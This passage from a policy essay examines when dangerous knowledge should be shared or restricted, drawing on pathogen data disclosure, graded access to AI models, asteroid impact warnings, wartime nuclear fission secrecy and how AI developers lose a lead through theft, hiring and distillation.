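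A deadline for publishing a security flaw gives the product's maker a reason to fix it quickly. Without one, a company could leave its customers exposed for years to avoid embarrassment. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the maker does nothing, the team publishes anyway.

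Wittmann's team worked in confidence with the screening industry for ten months. It had to decide whom to tell, and it included anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Microsoft reports that Jacob Beal, who works on screening software, said of such people that there was "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". In about July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA companies, about the flaw and shared the fixes. It set no fixed deadline and waited until companies had widely adopted the fixes.

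Coordinated disclosure needs a maker who can fix the flaw and a quick way to get the fix to users. DNA screening meets both conditions because a supplier can update its software, but most of biology meets neither. No company can patch the human immune system, so a 90-day delay before publishing a way around a vaccine would only postpone when attackers learned it.

### One model with different safeguards

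The idea of graded access to AI owes much to *Structured Access* (2022), in which AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane named and described it. AI developers had mostly been debating whether to publish their code and models. Shevlane pointed out that people can use a model as a tool without possessing it. The developer runs the model on its own computers, and users send requests and receive answers. Developers therefore don't have to choose between giving the model away and keeping everyone out.

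Customers open an account and may have to provide more proof of identity to use more dangerous functions. The developer checks this proof, and can record requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Shevlane stressed that users must not be able to remove the restrictions by altering the model or working out its design, so he preferred online services to software that runs on the user's own machine.

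Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, apply the same approach to biology and sort tools into four levels of risk. According to a summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), developers would let anyone use the safest tools, while users of the riskiest would have to document their project and work under their institution's supervision. An online service can also widen access, since a small laboratory can use a large model without buying the computers to run it.

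By 2026 the largest AI companies were using graded access in their commercial products. Anthropic sells one model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to selected testers. Cybersecurity is a natural place to start, because a request to find the weak points in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. A model given only the request has to refuse both or help both, but a company that knows its customers can tell them apart.

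In biology, *BioTIER* (2026) recommends sorting topics in a similar way. Developers would leave a very small set of catastrophic topics out of a model's training and have the model refuse general users' questions about them. Legitimate scientists could use controlled-access models for a larger set of topics, including general methods of engineering viruses. Biosecurity specialists could access the catastrophic topics only after further vetting, and would do so to test whether the safeguards work. The catastrophic topics match the last row of the table of payoffs, where the danger is too great even for approved users.

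Restricting access to an AI model works only while the developer protects the model's weights from theft and its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. The developer must also notice when a customer resells an account or uses the model's answers to train a rival. Even then, the restriction achieves little once somebody else releases an equally capable open-weight model, so its value depends on how long that takes. Developers also need to agree on what to restrict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that developers and policymakers have set no clear, consistent boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities, so a customer turned away by one company may get the same help from another.

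### Who might be shut out

Graded access gives a few people the power to refuse applicants, and they may refuse the wrong ones. A committee in Washington can easily check a professor at Stanford, but it may know nothing about a virologist at a small university in Indonesia. The *Science* proposal acknowledges this problem and, according to Newsmax, asks governments to make sure that biosecurity rules "do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations". But most of the data in the higher levels comes from the United States, according to a summary of the podcast *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, so Americans would make most of the first decisions.

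NIH's draft policy on human research data is a discouraging example of graded access. It concerns privacy and national security, not pathogens, but it too would require researchers to get permission. FABBS (2026), which represents behavioural and brain scientists, complained that the policy treats 11 types of data identically, regardless of the privacy risk, because NIH based it on rules meant for large, sensitive datasets. The open-access advocate Peter Suber, posting as petersuber, pointed out that the draft would also block researchers from certain countries, including China and Cuba. That would exclude people because of where they work, though the argument for graded access is that a gatekeeper can check them individually.

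Supporters can reply that a well-designed scheme would help poorer scientists, because a trusted research environment would let someone with a modest computer analyse data that would otherwise need an expensive machine. This is a good answer if those scientists don't have to pay for access, but Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that user fees could support the platform once it is running. The budget would have to include free places for poorer laboratories from the start.

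A company that chooses who may test its most dangerous model can exclude the independent critics most likely to embarrass it, and the testers it chooses may soften their criticism to keep their access. The IBBIS scheme handles this better, because a committee at another organisation decides who sees Microsoft's data. An endowment also gives a donor less influence than a grant that must be renewed every year. AI companies could copy both features, but they would still have to decide who should run the scheme.

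Academic developers may not want to restrict their tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, reports that such committees took years to start rewarding scientists for open software. Most of these committees still would not count a restricted release as an achievement. The developer would also have to maintain an online service for years, while posting the model publicly costs almost nothing. Funders could pay for the service, but changing the promotion criteria will probably take longer.

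### Leaks, preprints and old data

One leak can permanently end a restriction, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold the files. If each approved user has a 1% chance of leaking them each year, and the users act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with ten users and 39% with fifty. This is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous data inside a secure system, where a careless or dishonest user has no complete copy to leak.

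A leak also does less harm if people have used the time before it to prepare. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. He secretly brought the main software makers together, and they released their fixes on the same day in July. Kaminsky had hoped to keep the details quiet for another month, but they leaked after 13 days. The leak gave users less time to install the fixes, but the makers had already spent months writing them. With pathogen data there may be no fix to install, so scientists would have to use the delay to develop vaccines, treatments or better screening.

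Preprints, which scientists post online before journal review, create another gap because an editor cannot restrict a paper that has already been online for six months. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford therefore argued that oversight must come earlier, according to Bionity's *Open sharing of biotechnology research*. They suggested checking for dangers at preregistration, when scientists record a study's plan before they begin. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly ask scientists to classify data before collecting it. Wittmann's release did not need such a rule because the team voluntarily left the sensitive details out of their preprint.

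Much pathogen data is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues would not restrict existing data, because restricting what anyone can download only inconveniences honest researchers. Their proposal assumes that the most useful functional data has yet to be produced. Producing this data takes money and expertise, so a gatekeeper has fewer sources to watch than if anyone could do it.

Nobody knows how much biological data would have to be restricted. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* estimates 1%. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, considers it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. If models can learn the same things from animal viruses, a rule that covers only human pathogens will fail, but a broader one would burden thousands of scientists who pose no danger. Bloomfield and colleagues propose to find out by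 training models with and without particular datasets and comparing their abilities. Governments should run those tests before they fix the levels in law, since a dataset that adds nothing to a model's dangerous abilities belongs at level 0.

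## Asteroid impacts as a test of the case for openness

Astronomers publish the orbits of dangerous asteroids for anyone to use. They do not need to restrict access, because knowing where an asteroid will be does not help anyone make it hit the Earth. An asteroid also cannot respond to a published defence, as a terrorist might. Predictions improve when more people observe, since one telescope can watch while another is under cloud or in daylight. Early on, nobody can tell which country is in danger, so an accurate warning is useful to all of them.

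This makes asteroids the easiest case for openness. Even so, some scientists and officials have defended secrecy about them.

### From a moving dot to a probability

A new asteroid appears in a telescope's images as a dot that moves against the stars. The observer measures its position and sends the figures to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects them for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). The centre posts likely near-Earth objects online so that other observers can look for them. *Dealing with the Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Harris and colleagues, 2003) reported that more than 80 observing centres were doing this follow-up work, mostly with volunteers.

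Specialists then calculate which orbits fit the observations. One group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California and another in Italy do this separately, so each can catch the other's mistakes. They follow the possible orbits forward to the next close approach. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit the Earth, weighted by how well each fits the observations. By the time of the approach, the asteroid's possible positions usually form a long, thin line, because a tiny error in its estimated speed grows over the years into a large error in its position along the orbit.

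The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. A workshop in Turin endorsed it in June 1999. An asteroid a kilometre wide reaches level 1 when the probability of impact is one in a million, while a 100-metre asteroid reaches it at one in 10,000. Level 10 means that a collision is certain and would cause a global catastrophe.

### The alarm of March 1998

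Astronomers needed the new scale because they had recently alarmed people around the world by mistake. Chapman (1999), who took part in the affair, describes it in detail in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*.

Jim Scotti discovered the asteroid 1997 XF11 from Arizona on 6 December 1997. The following March, an observer in Texas sent new measurements of its position to Brian Marsden, who ran the Minor Planet Center. Marsden normally held such data back for a month, but he used these himself and found that the asteroid might pass only 46,000 km from the Earth in October 2028. On 11 March he announced this without consulting outside colleagues, and told journalists that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Other astronomers worked out from his figures that the chance was about one in 1,000. The asteroid was one or two kilometres wide, large enough to threaten civilisation.

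Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at JPL asked for the unpublished positions and received them about two hours later. They took 15 minutes to show that the asteroid would miss. Its possible positions formed a line more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and no part of the line touched the Earth. The next day Eleanor Helin found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which put the miss distance at nearly a million kilometres.

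JPL's *Asteroid will miss Earth by comfortable distance in 2028* (1998) confirms that Yeomans and Chodas had ruled out an impact before anyone found the old photographs, though many people credited the photographs with ruling it out. Marsden (1999), in *1997 XF11*, called the episode "science working at its best", since his announcement had prompted the search for them. Chapman thinks Marsden should never have made the announcement, and this evidence favours Chapman.

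Marsden had published an alarming conclusion while holding back the data that others needed to check it. Publishing both or waiting a day would have been better. But open data would not have been enough, because nobody had the job of checking it. Chapman points out that JPL could have ruled out the impact weeks earlier from positions already online.

The IAU then introduced a voluntary 72-hour review, and the Minor Planet Center began to release more data sooner. In July, NASA (1998) announced an office at JPL to coordinate its work on near-Earth objects. NASA also wanted 24 hours' notice of any announcement, which some people saw as secrecy.

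Discretion caused trouble too. In 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He asked colleagues to check his paper, then put it on his website without announcing it. The moderator of an internet newsletter found it there and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world reported the risk. Since 2002 JPL has avoided such accusations by routinely listing possible impacts on a public website. Most are removed from the list after a few more observations.

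### The asteroid that reached 3%

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, roughly the size of the one that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908. An impact could have destroyed a city but not civilisation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | The chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 passes 1%, and the asteroid reaches level 3 on the Torino scale |
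| 29 January 2025 | The International Asteroid Warning Network formally warns the United Nations |
| 18 February 2025 | The chance peaks at 3.1% |
| 24 February 2025 | It has fallen to about 0.004% |
| June 2025 | The chance of hitting the Moon instead stands at 4.3% |
| February 2026 | New observations rule out the Moon as well |

According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), this was the network's first formal warning.

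The figure climbed for three weeks and then suddenly fell, as usually happens when a harmless asteroid looks dangerous at first. A reader who saw the climb might have expected it to continue. Suppose the line of possible positions is a million kilometres long and crosses the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 km. The chance rises to 3.2% if the Earth is still on the line, because the Earth now covers a larger share of it, and drops to zero otherwise.

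Before those observations, the Earth had about a 40% chance of staying on the line, so the average forecast was unchanged at 1.3% (40% of 3.2%). The rise to 3.2% is therefore no reason to expect another rise. The probability also rises for an asteroid that will hit, but Morrison and colleagues expected far more threats to end with a sudden drop to zero.

Astronomers could delay announcements until the chance of an impact is higher, which would spare the public most false alarms. But Morrison and colleagues note that fewer observers might then look for the asteroid, so the uncertainty would last longer.

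The last doubt about asteroid 2024 YR4 ended early because two astronomers, Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit, realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might just detect it in February 2026 (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Most of their colleagues had assumed that nobody would see it again until 2028. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* puts the miss distance at more than 20,000 km. The latest result, from September, is that the asteroid cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*).

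### Whether to announce a hopeless impact

In February 2003 Geoffrey Sommer, a researcher at RAND, told a scientific meeting in Denver that the public might be better off not knowing about some impacts. He argued that if nobody could stop the asteroid or move people out of its way, a warning would save no lives, and panic and overreaction would make the remaining time worse. The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* quotes him as saying that if extinction is inevitable, "ignorance for the populace is bliss". He expected both politicians and the public to overreact.

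His other work was more moderate. Sommer (2004) focused mainly on the social costs of false alarms, and complained that analysts often treat uncertain costs as zero. He also argued that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them. The worry was reasonable, because some observers had praised the 1998 announcement on the grounds that the publicity might bring them more money.

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University who studies disasters, disagreed with Sommer at the same meeting. He said that he would want to know and that no bureaucrat should decide otherwise (Amos, *Preparing for The Big One*, 2003). He also disputed the prediction of panic, citing five decades of research showing that people rarely lost control in earthquakes, tornadoes and air crashes (Space Daily, *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact*, 2003). He thought that officials who hide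 information for fear of hysteria may lose the public's trust, and with it any chance that people will follow an emergency plan.

A false alarm in Hawaii in January 2018 was close to a test. The state sent a phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way, and took 38 minutes to correct it. Many people believed they were about to die, and they mostly looked for information, called their families or tried to find shelter. The alert still did harm, and one man who had a heart attack shortly afterwards sued the state.

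Research on false alarms gives some support to Sommer's later work. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where false alarms were more common, presumably because people there took warnings less seriously. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas left before a hurricane. These findings are a reason to check warnings carefully, but not to hide true ones.

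All this evidence concerns dangers that last minutes or days. Nobody knows whether people would keep farms and hospitals running for three years if they were certain everyone would then die, and Sommer may be right that those years would be terrible.

His proposal has other weaknesses. He was one of Morrison's co-authors, and in their chapter they expect either decades of warning of an asteroid impact or none. Decades would be enough time to try to deflect the asteroid. Comets from the outer solar system are the main exception, because astronomers might see one only months before it arrived. Officials could also be wrong that nothing can be done, and an outsider might think of something, as Rivkin and de Wit did when they found a way to observe 2024 YR4 two years early.

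A policy of silence would also do harm when no asteroid was coming. If people knew that the government would hide a hopeless impact, they could never trust its assurances that they were safe. And many people would want to know about an impact they could not survive, so that they could spend their remaining time with their families.

### Fireballs on military satellites

American military satellites that watch for missile launches and nuclear explosions also detect fireballs, the flashes that small asteroids make when they explode in the atmosphere. For years the military shared some of its fireball data with scientists. Morrison and colleagues cite a study of 136 events between 1975 and 1992, which suggested that the largest explosion in a typical year is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

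The National Optical Astronomy Observatory's *Report recommends program to reduce asteroid threat* (2003) describes a workshop that asked the Pentagon to share such data faster. Faster sharing can matter for safety as well as science. In June 2002, while India and Pakistan were close to war, a fireball exploded over the Mediterranean. The American general Simon Worden told Congress that if it had exploded over South Asia, either side might have mistaken it for a nuclear attack.

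In 2009 the military stopped sharing its fireball data and classified it, apparently to avoid revealing how well its sensors worked. In January 2013 the Air Force and NASA agreed to publish such data. A month later an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people, most of them by broken glass.

JPL now lists each fireball's date, location and energy online, often with its altitude and speed. The Canadian astronomer Peter Brown and his colleagues used satellite records and other measurements to estimate that asteroids tens of metres wide might hit the Earth up to ten times as often as telescope surveys had suggested. The estimate matters for planning because surveys have found only a small share of asteroids that size.

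The military still does not publish the error margins for its speed measurements. Two Harvard astronomers, Amir Siraj and Avi Loeb, have argued that a fireball in 2014 was moving so fast that it must have come from another star. US Space Command supported them, but other astronomers are doubtful because some of the published speeds do not match measurements from the ground. Outsiders can't settle the question without the error margins.

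Secrecy about the sensors is reasonable, since an enemy might use the details to hide a missile launch. But the 2013 agreement suggests that the military could have protected its sensors without withholding everything else, so the interruption was probably unnecessary.

### The deflection dilemma

Publishing ways to change an asteroid's orbit might be harmful, even if publishing the orbit itself is not. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that a country able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it.

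Simple geometry shows why this worried them. Suppose a system can shift an asteroid's path by ten Earth radii by the time it arrives. Ignoring gravity, defenders need to deflect asteroids whose paths cross a disc the size of the Earth. But the system could also make an asteroid hit the Earth if it would otherwise have passed within ten radii. A disc of that radius has 100 times the area, so for every asteroid that defenders need to push away, about 99 others pass close enough for someone to push in.

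Chapman estimates that a natural impact large enough to threaten civilisation happens once every few hundred thousand years. Sagan and Ostro thought that, over any period governments plan for, misuse of a deflection system was a greater danger than such an impact. They supported searching for asteroids, but wanted to build one only after astronomers found a real threat. Some engineers also wanted to wait, because asteroids differ so much in strength and composition that it is hard to design a system without knowing the target. Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, wanted to start experiments sooner.

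The main objection to the warning is that an asteroid would be a very poor weapon. An attacker would have to wait years for it to arrive, and other countries could see it coming, push it away or retaliate. Hitting one country and sparing others would also require precise steering, whereas defenders can push an asteroid off course in any direction. Any government able to steer one that precisely probably has missiles that can reach their targets in half an hour. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would not care about precision or delay, but would still need a space programme. A public catalogue of orbits also makes misuse harder, because astronomers everywhere could notice that an asteroid had changed course.

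In September 2022 NASA tested asteroid deflection by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes. NASA chose a target that posed no danger to the Earth and published the results. Aiming a kilometre-wide asteroid at the Earth would be far harder than slightly changing the orbit of an object 160 metres wide, so the test did little to create the danger that Sagan and Ostro feared.

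Some information about deflection has been withheld for less serious reasons. Secrecy News' *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report* describes how NASA refused to release the full, unclassified 272-page analysis behind its 2007 conclusions. A contractor explained that NASA had printed it as a "thank you" to the people who worked on it.

A deflection mission that fails is more likely than an attack. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) warned that a mission could accidentally move the risk from one place to another. For example, a push that is too weak might move the impact from one country to its neighbour. The neighbour would want to see the calculations before the launch, which is a strong argument for sharing them. Melamed, in *Planetary Defense*, notes that a joint mission could require the United States to share technology with potential adversaries. An independent body could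 coordinate the mission while protecting the technology, but no such body exists.

### What carries over to pathogens and AI

News of a disease outbreak or of dangerous behavior by an AI system is like news of an asteroid, since it usually warns people without helping anyone create the danger. The asteroid cases suggest that people who have such warnings should share the underlying data quickly and make someone responsible for checking the warnings. The cases also suggest that keeping bad news from the public to prevent panic is usually a mistake.

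The asteroid cases provide very little evidence about dual-use knowledge such as a virus's genetic sequence, because knowing an asteroid's orbit does not enable anyone to make one. Only the deflection dilemma resembles the problem with pathogens and AI, and it is mild because so few organisations can reach an asteroid.

Astronomers also have little reason to hide what they find, since nobody is to blame for an asteroid. A laboratory that has leaked a virus, or a company that has lost control of an AI model, may face lawsuits and lose its funding if it discloses what happened. Voluntary openness has mostly worked for asteroids, but the law may need to require laboratories and companies to report such accidents.

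## How long can dangerous knowledge be kept secret?

An astronomer could not hide an asteroid's orbit for long, because other telescopes would find it. Secrets in physics, biology and AI are also hard to keep, since anyone who runs the same experiment should get the same result. Yet those who favour secrecy for national advantage assume that a state can keep a discovery to itself long enough to matter. Scientists who withhold results for everyone's safety also need the secret to last until somebody has prepared a defence.

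The best-documented case is physicists' attempt to hide what they knew about nuclear fission. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), the main history of American nuclear secrecy, covers that voluntary effort and the official system that replaced it.

### The physicists' silence

Splitting a uranium nucleus with a neutron releases energy. If it also releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. By the end of January 1939, physicists everywhere had heard about fission, so Szilard could hope to hide only the next finding, how many neutrons each split releases.

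Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, he describes proposing that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), explains why the letter had so little effect. Szilard had promised to send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything, and for weeks none came. Two days after Szilard's letter, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi said he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy, so the French had every reason to expect him to publish first.

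In March the groups in Paris and New York independently found that fission releases neutrons. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the same month, and Szilard's friends organised a more serious scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record the date so that nobody lost credit, but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Bohr, though he doubted that it would work.

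Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and did not believe everyone would keep to the pact. He also needed published successes to raise money for nuclear power, and he thought copies would reach Germany anyway. An American news service had made matters worse by wrongly reporting that a laboratory in Washington had already announced the crucial result.

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Publication therefore sped up a dangerous competition, as Szilard had feared.

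After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission. Americans kept publishing for several months, then began to withhold important results one at a time.

| Result | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations suggesting that a nuclear reactor could work | Szilard, February 1940 | He asked the *Physical Review* not to print them |
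| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | A senior colleague, George Pegram, asked Fermi to keep the figure secret |
| A reactor should produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could sustain fission | Louis Turner, May 1940 | Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper |
| Uranium struck by neutrons turns into neptunium, the step before plutonium | McMillan and Abelson, June 1940 | They published, without seeing the connection with fission |

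Physicists as far away as Britain protested about the last paper. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what to hold back. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, 18 months before the United States entered the war and without government involvement.

Publishing the neptunium paper was a slip that undid part of this work. In July 1940 the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had read the paper, told the German army that a reactor might produce a new explosive element. Although he expected the element to be neptunium rather than plutonium, he had worked out most of Turner's idea within about a month. Weart thought Turner's paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, but Weizsäcker's report suggests that withholding it gained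 very little.

### The graphite figure

The carbon result is the secret most likely to have changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. The main options were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare kind of hydrogen and was very scarce.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs. His figure was more than twice Fermi's secret one, and the Germans concentrated on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Physicists in Britain also overestimated the absorption, but unlike Bothe, they could eventually compare their work with Fermi's. Weart concludes that if Fermi had published his figure, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

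Park, Herzele and Koeth, in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), dispute the usual story that Bothe's mistakes ended the German work on graphite. They argue that his graphite really was unsuitable because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any Fermi tested. They also found that both sides used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so the American figures were less accurate than people have assumed. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, EPJ, tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as they did Bothe. The Americans succeeded because later that year they found an unusually pure source of petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania.

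The Germans could still have inferred from Fermi's earlier figure that purer graphite would work, but they probably did not need it. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the boron problem in 1941, and army officials decided that heavy water from occupied Norway would be cheaper than purifying graphite.

The larger obstacle was that Germany never tried very hard to build a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's view that German officials and scientists did not expect anyone to finish a bomb in time to use it in the war. A better moderator alone would not have changed that judgement. The silence about graphite may have delayed Germany somewhat, but the evidence that it prevented a German bomb is weak.

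### What Flerov noticed

The public could also see that scientists were publishing less. During the war, TIME reported that American scientific journals had adopted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* was so short of material that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and no new papers on fission by any of the leading people in the field. He reasoned that they must all be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build one.

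Breit's committee could have hidden this clue only by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission under the same names. Writing these papers would have taken a lot of work from people busy with the bomb, and a specialist might have noticed the drop in quality.

By the time Flerov wrote his letter, spies had already told the Soviet government more than he could infer. In the autumn of 1941 a source in London passed on a secret British study that concluded a uranium bomb was feasible. Stalin approved a small research programme in September 1942. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, read the stolen reports the following spring and learned which methods the British and Americans considered promising. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

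The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway cites estimates that Soviet scientists would have needed until 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that view, perfect security would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years.

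The United States also released some information on purpose. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of the project that mentioned the failed appeal of 1939. It explained the general physics but left out the details of how the bombs worked. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable information, that a bomb was possible.

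### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to find out whether the remaining secrets would stop the next country to seek a bomb, the "nth country", from designing one using public sources.

The laboratory hired three physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recent doctorates but had never worked on weapons. They could read anything in the open literature but nothing classified. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's specialists worked out what would have happened and sent back the result.

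The Nth Country Experiment took about three person-years of work over two and a half years. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) contains the team's account of its progress from basic concepts to a final design. The team chose the harder of the two weapon types used in 1945, and weapons specialists apparently judged its design credible, though much of the report is still secret. Selden then joined the laboratory's design group, and a related laboratory report includes an epilogue he wrote after almost half a year there.

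The experiment shows that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer kept the basic design of a fission bomb from competent physicists, but not that three people could build one. The participants had no uranium or plutonium, did not have to shape any metal or explosives, and never tested anything. Experts who knew what a working bomb looked like also answered their questions about experiments, and a new nuclear state would lack that help. Without it, a real team might have spent years on misleading measurements, as Bothe's experience suggests.

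### What documents leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skills would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the weapon even if it had every surviving document. The paper concludes that the world could, in this limited sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

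The founders of Los Alamos underestimated this kind of knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

The United States later had the same trouble with its own weapons. Around 2000 it needed to make more of a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last produced in the 1980s. The factory was gone, few of the people who had worked there remained, and the written records were incomplete. Engineers followed the old process, but the material they made did not work properly. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the people who first made Fogbank had not known.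 Solving the problem took years and tens of millions of dollars.

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, governments should worry more about people than documents. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* examines where new nuclear states find their workforce. In the 1990s, unemployed Soviet weapons scientists were the obvious candidates. The United States, Japan and European countries paid for a centre in Moscow that gave these scientists civilian research, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad.

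A lack of tacit knowledge is only one of many obstacles to building a nuclear weapon. British scientists had gained practical experience at Los Alamos, while Soviet scientists relied mostly on stolen papers. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb three years before Britain, because Stalin gave his programme far more labour and money. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists many other things a country needs, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and an organisation able to manage a huge construction project. A shortage of skill delays a rich and determined state, but it may stop a small group altogether.

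### How AI developers lose a lead

AI developers have tacit knowledge too. An experienced researcher knows which promising ideas have failed and can often tell early that a training run is going wrong. But someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need this knowledge.

Rivals can catch up without theft if they discover the same method independently, which is more likely once a competitor's product has shown that it works. DeepSeek may have matched OpenAI's o1 this way.

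Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, because they remember which approaches worked even if they are forbidden to take files. California, where many American AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta offered very large pay packages to hire researchers from its rivals.

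Theft happens, although outsiders rarely learn how much. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was secretly working with Chinese firms. Model weights have also leaked without help from a foreign government. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

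The most disputed route is distilling a rival's model, which means training a new model on its answers. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

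These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and they offer much better evidence of how often the companies copied answers than of how much they gained. In *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the claims. It also reports that foreign developers buy conversation logs from legitimate customers, which a company cannot prevent by closing fake accounts. The American start-up Thinking Machines has reportedly used the same technique, training a model partly on material from a Chinese one.

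A made-up example shows why closing one route may achieve little. Suppose a rival using only one route would need an average of 24 months to match a new capability through independent discovery, 24 through hiring, 12 through theft and 6 through distillation. If each route's chance of success stays the same from month to month and the routes are independent, their monthly chances add up to 1/3 (1/24 + 1/24 + 1/12 + 1/6), so the lead lasts three months on average.

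| What the developer prevents | Average length of the lead |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months |
| Theft | 4 months |
| Distillation | 6 months |
| Theft and distillation | 12 months |
| Theft, distillation and hiring | 24 months |

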